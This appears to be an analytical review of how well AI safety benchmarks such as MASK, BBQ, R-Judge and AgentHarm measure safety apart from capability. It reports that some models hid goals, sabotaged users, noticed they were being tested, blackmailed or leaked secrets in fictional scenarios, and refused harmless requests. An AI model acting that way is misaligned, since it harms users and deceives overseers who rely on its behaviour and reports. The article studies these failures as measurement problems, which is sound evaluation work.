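The post's main objection, which would apply even to a strict threshold, is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The most worrying case is a model that hides such goals and behaves well so that people will trust and deploy it. That model would have a strong incentive to be honest on MASK, so the test cannot distinguish it from an aligned model.

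The author also argued that MASK measures whether a model puts helpfulness ahead of honesty under pressure, which isn't closely related to whether it pursues goals of its own. A model could be honest and still have dangerous goals. Training models to score well on MASK would make the score even less informative. The author thought no existing benchmark could provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, and preferred alignment audits and "control", meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is misaligned.

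A benchmark's correlation with capabilities cannot settle this dispute, because it does not show whether a better score makes a catastrophe less likely. That would take evidence that the score predicts harmful behaviour in other settings. Knowledge of weapons, as measured by WMDP, rises closely with general capability but is plainly relevant to misuse, which is why xAI tests for it. MASK, by contrast, could be a good measure of honesty under pressure, separate from capability, and still be a poor measure of loss-of-control risk.

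A week later, the author republished the post on their blog, AI Lab Watch, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, adding that xAI had not replied and that nobody had voiced disagreement. xAI had already conceded in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. MASK's developers never presented it as a test for hidden goals, and Mazeika called it "only a first step".

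MASK is arguably still useful as one-sided evidence. If a model lies readily whenever a prompt gives it a reason to, its developers have less reason to trust its reports about its own work, whatever its goals are. But a low lie rate doesn't justify trusting those reports, and a release threshold makes a similar mistake when it treats a passing score as evidence of acceptable risk.

### The threshold disappears and the score is "rectified"

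xAI (2025) kept the MASK threshold, word for word, in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025, which it wrote to comply with a new Californian law on frontier AI. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped it. That version names no benchmark for loss of control and sets no numerical limit. xAI now reviews risk tiers, adds safety margins and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The critics had a point that one honesty score was a poor basis for a release decision, and a broader judgement could be better. But outsiders can no longer check a model's result against a published limit.

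xAI had started to use other evidence before it dropped the threshold. For Grok 4.20, released in April 2026, it ran an automated alignment audit, in which another system builds scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The rate of sabotage against users was 14%, down from 23% for Grok 4. This is closer to what the critics wanted, although in 9% of the audit scenarios the model said that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that it could also have noticed without saying so.

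xAI suggested that better instruction-following might explain why Grok 4.20 lied less on MASK than Grok 4. If so, part of the gain in honesty came from a capability. The same improvement had a cost in the audit, where system prompts that encouraged misuse led to violations in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. The comparison on MASK is also uncertain. xAI did not explain how it had modified the test, and it gave Grok 4 the same 43% that it had reported on the original. Either the changes made no difference to Grok 4, or xAI compared scores from two versions.

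The next change in scoring was larger. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. This change has some merit. A commenter on the LessWrong post had objected that a modern model knows it isn't a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo. However, a tourist who asks the zoo's assistant about woolly mammoths gets a false answer under either scoring rule. MASK also often creates pressure by assigning a role, so a generous reading of "role-playing" could excuse much of the behaviour the benchmark is meant to detect.

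Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on this version, which xAI described as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90% for the next model, following a correction five days after the card's original date. With rates this close to zero, the test can show little further improvement. The drop from 27% to 0.67% cannot be read as an equal gain in honesty, because both the model and the scoring changed. To separate the two effects, xAI would have to publish one model's score under both sets of rules.

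## Two 2026 audits of whether safety benchmarks measure capability

Most of the correlations so far come from the people who built the benchmarks, and each group chose its own measure of capability and its own models. Two audits from 2026 instead ran existing benchmarks on shared sets of models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues examined in detail four benchmarks that test the safety of AI agents, which are models that act through tools.

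Both audits use two ideas from psychology. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different properties. A safety benchmark's low correlation with capabilities is evidence only of discriminant validity. Two benchmarks that scored models by coin flip would both have low correlations with capabilities, but their scores would not agree with each other.

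### What 48 benchmarks have in common

Desai and colleagues ran 53 instruction-tuned models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model barely beat the median one and four because the ranking depended on whether models formatted their answers as required. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared rank correlations within and between groups.

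The average correlation between capability benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher than between safety benchmarks with the same label. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, as the Safetywashing critique would predict.

However, when Desai and colleagues compared the four groups' absolute correlations with capability benchmarks and with benchmarks of other safety concepts, the average difference was only 0.04. The correlations with capability were strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. More capable models looked less safe on those tests, so a developer could not present added capability as progress on them.

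The unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP, where ignorance about weapons counts as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions in the audit. The researchers scored refusals as wrong answers, so a model can look ignorant because it declined to answer.

Refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) separated clearly from capability and from each other. With both scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was -0.42, meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Over-refusal tests were designed to catch a failure that refusal tests miss, and they seem to do so. The two kinds of test may still not measure independent traits, since a single readiness to refuse could raise one score and lower the other.

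Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks resembled each other more when they shared a score format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by a language model). In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for a shared concept. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to refusal tests with written answers.

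The effects of format and concept are hard to separate in that comparison. The regression covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge, while none of the others did. The bias benchmarks give better evidence. Scores for race and gender bias from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. Agreement between two tests can therefore come from their design rather than from the property they are meant to measure.

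### BBQ-accuracy as a reasoning test

BBQ, the social bias benchmark whose disambiguated part tracked capability in 2024, yields both an accuracy score and a bias score. Developers more often report accuracy. Desai and colleagues took its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ-accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. (Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were not distinguishable from each other in this audit, so "general capability test" would do as well.)

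Their explanation starts from an item in which a man and a woman both go to the gym and the question is which of them is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. This explanation is plausible, but the 2024 results suggest that the disambiguated items are a more likely source of the overlap, because in those the model only has to find the answer in the passage. The audit averaged the results for ambiguous and disambiguated items, so it's hard to tell which kind is responsible.

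The concern has some practical weight because three of the 11 commercial model releases that Desai and colleagues checked, from April 2025 to March 2026, reported BBQ-accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. They call it "often" the only bias benchmark in recent releases, which is fair for releases that report one, but the other eight reported none. Anthropic has also published BBQ results alongside separate evaluations of political even-handedness and election integrity, so counting bias benchmarks somewhat understates what the company tests.

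### One set of answers, several correlations

Wang and colleagues show how much can depend on the scoring formula alone. One of their four benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

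$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In the version tested, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $1.054/1.527 = 0.690$. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

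Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, does not reward that program. Its correlation with capability is also much lower. The table gives each metric's rank correlation, across 20 models, with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
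|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The choice of metric determines whether R-Judge counts as a capability test under the 2024 threshold of 0.40. Choosing specificity would be a poor way to settle the question, because a program that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score.

In the table, balanced accuracy tracks capability more closely than either recall or specificity, the two scores it averages, probably because models differ in how readily they call a record unsafe. This readiness raises recall and lowers specificity, so averaging the two largely cancels it and leaves the ability to tell the records apart. Mistral Nemo recognised 80% of the safe records but only about 46% of the unsafe ones, while GPT-4.1 recognised 61% and about 91%. Mistral Nemo therefore has the higher specificity, even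 though GPT-4.1 is clearly better at telling safe records from unsafe ones. Specificity probably looks independent of capability because it reflects both skill and readiness to call records unsafe, and that readiness is not obviously a safety property.

The number of models also matters. The Specificity score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models, but Fisher's transformation gives a rough confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.97, so the true relationship could have been only moderate.

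Comparisons between safety benchmarks were just as fragile. On seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of -0.64 with AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, suggesting that models that judged better behaved worse. On 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

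### Does the coefficient reflect past training?

One objection to the original method was that a positive correlation may reflect the extra safety work in newer models rather than the benchmark's content. Wang and colleagues' data allow two partial tests of this objection, though they did not set out to settle it.

The first is to add newer models. They measured misaligned conduct by giving each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and avoiding these acts was -0.44. When they added 19 newer models, the correlation across all 40 weakened to -0.16. Among the 19 alone, it was 0.07.

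The correlation may not have changed between the two panels. The estimated change was 0.27, with a 95% interval from -0.25 to 0.78, and the intervals around -0.44 and -0.16 also include zero. Before the last round of testing, Wang and colleagues predicted that the new interval would exclude -0.44, but it did not. A shift in this direction would be consistent with recent safety training having changed the relationship, and it resembles the change of sign on MASK. A different mix of developers is not enough to explain the shift, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of -0.17.

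The second test compares models from the same developer. If a benchmark's content determined its correlation with capability, the correlation should be roughly similar for each developer. The table shows the correlations for the six developers with at least four models, on the misconduct scenarios and on jailbreak resistance.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding misaligned acts | Number of models |
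|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | -0.90 | 5 |
| Google | -0.40 | -0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | -0.40 | -0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | -0.40 | -1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 0.26 | -0.14 | |

The averages are near zero, but the results differ greatly by developer. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI were safer on both tests, while more capable models from Meta, Google and Mistral were less safe on both. Scores also varied widely among models of similar capability from different developers. On a scale where 1 means never blackmailing or leaking, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

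Each row is weak evidence by itself. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a correlation of exactly -1.00 will occur by chance one time in 24. Anthropic's models also nearly all scored close to the maximum, where small differences decide the ranks. Still, the correlation has the same sign on both tests for five of the six developers, which is hard to explain if the coefficient depends only on the benchmark. How developers trained their models seems to matter a good deal for tests of conduct.

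The objection looks weaker for tests that depend on getting an answer right. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on models released before October 2024 and on those released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The difference that marks BBQ-accuracy as a reasoning test was 0.12 for the older models and 0.18 for the newer ones. Splitting by date doesn't remove differences in safety training within each period, but the BBQ result doesn't depend on one generation of models.

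### Low correlations that come from noise

A safety benchmark can also have a low capabilities correlation because its scores are unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models rather than chance. Testers often estimate it by splitting the items into two halves and checking whether both halves rank the models alike. It runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. If the errors in two tests are independent, then

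$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and a reasonable guide for rank correlations.

Suppose the true correlation between capability and some safety property is 0.8. The capabilities score has a reliability of 0.9, but the safety benchmark is short and its results erratic, with a reliability of 0.25. The observed correlation will be about

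$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.25} \approx 0.38.$$

That is below the 0.40 threshold, so the benchmark would count as decorrelated from capability, but the low correlation could result from having too few items. Adding good items would raise the correlation again, so a designer who looked only at this coefficient would have a reason not to improve the test.

Noise of this kind does not explain the results on misaligned acts. Wang and colleagues estimate that test's reliability at 0.70, based on how well the blackmail and leaking scenarios agree, and the reliabilities of MMLU and GPQA at 0.96 and 0.97. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities changes -0.44 to about -0.53 and -0.16 to about -0.19. These estimates don't account for variation between runs, because the researchers ran each model only once per benchmark.

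Few benchmark makers give readers enough information for this correction. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% test models on fixed data. They argue that it is hard to distinguish an improvement from noise unless the makers also document sources of randomness, such as prompt wording, random seeds and the version of the judge. The makers of 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically just with a disclaimer. A capabilities correlation would be much easier to interpret if they also reported a reliability estimate.

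### Tests of manipulation that do not agree

Even reliable measurements of manipulation in one setting can fail to predict how models rank in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in five settings, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairwise correlations were negative. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Zaman and colleagues took this as a sign that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

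Noise probably contributed. One setting ranked the models on only 18 games each, and with six models a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45. But noise in the scores would have to be extreme to hide a strong common trait. For a true correlation of 0.8 to show up as 0.055, two equally reliable tests would each need a reliability of about 0.07, which is close to random.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) later measured the noise directly by running nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. It cites the 0.055 result as the closest earlier work. Eight of the tests had reliabilities of at least 0.82, but their average correlation with one another was 0.25, and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29. The five tests of honest persuasion correlated moderately, at 0.56, while the three reliable tests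 of manipulation had an average correlation of 0.03.

Those three tests also relate to capability in three different ways. With scores reversed so that higher means safer, the correlations were:

- -0.58 for a game in which the model must trick another model into saying a codeword
- 0.04 for a game in which it plays a con artist asking for money
- 0.57 for a task in which it writes misleading evidence for a false claim

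The con-artist game would easily pass a check for safetywashing. But passing would be weak evidence of what the game measures, because models that do well on it do not reliably do well on other tests of manipulation.

Dementaviciute and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to scores that combine ability and willingness. On the false-claim task, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of defending it in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its persuasion score. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. Strong models may be both better at manipulation and more likely to decline it, and these tendencies can cancel out in a combined score. A coefficient near zero could then result from two strong, opposing relationships with capability, even on a test with hardly any noise.

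A safety benchmark therefore needs convergent validity as well as separation from capability. Its makers should be able to name other tests of the same property and show that they rank models in a similar order. That is difficult if the property is vague. Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of the benchmarks in their review tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. They describe many safety scores as proxies for proxies, since the designers first reduce an idea such as "safety" to a set of prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. They also warn that such scores may mainly reflect capabilities, though they rely on earlier work for this and did not compute new correlations.

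Agreement between two tests can also mislead if both track capability, so the agreement that remains after adjusting for capability is more informative. Scores on two of the persuasion tests, one on political and social opinions and one on eating less meat, had a correlation of 0.56, which disappeared once Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of the scores that capability predicts.

Wang and colleagues found one good example of two safety tests agreeing after adjustment for capability. Adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance across 19 models. Jailbreak resistance was nearly unrelated to capability in the original panel (0.08). The two tests use different tasks, but their results should correlate because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and two models are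 missing because they produced no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored as very safe, the estimate would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.
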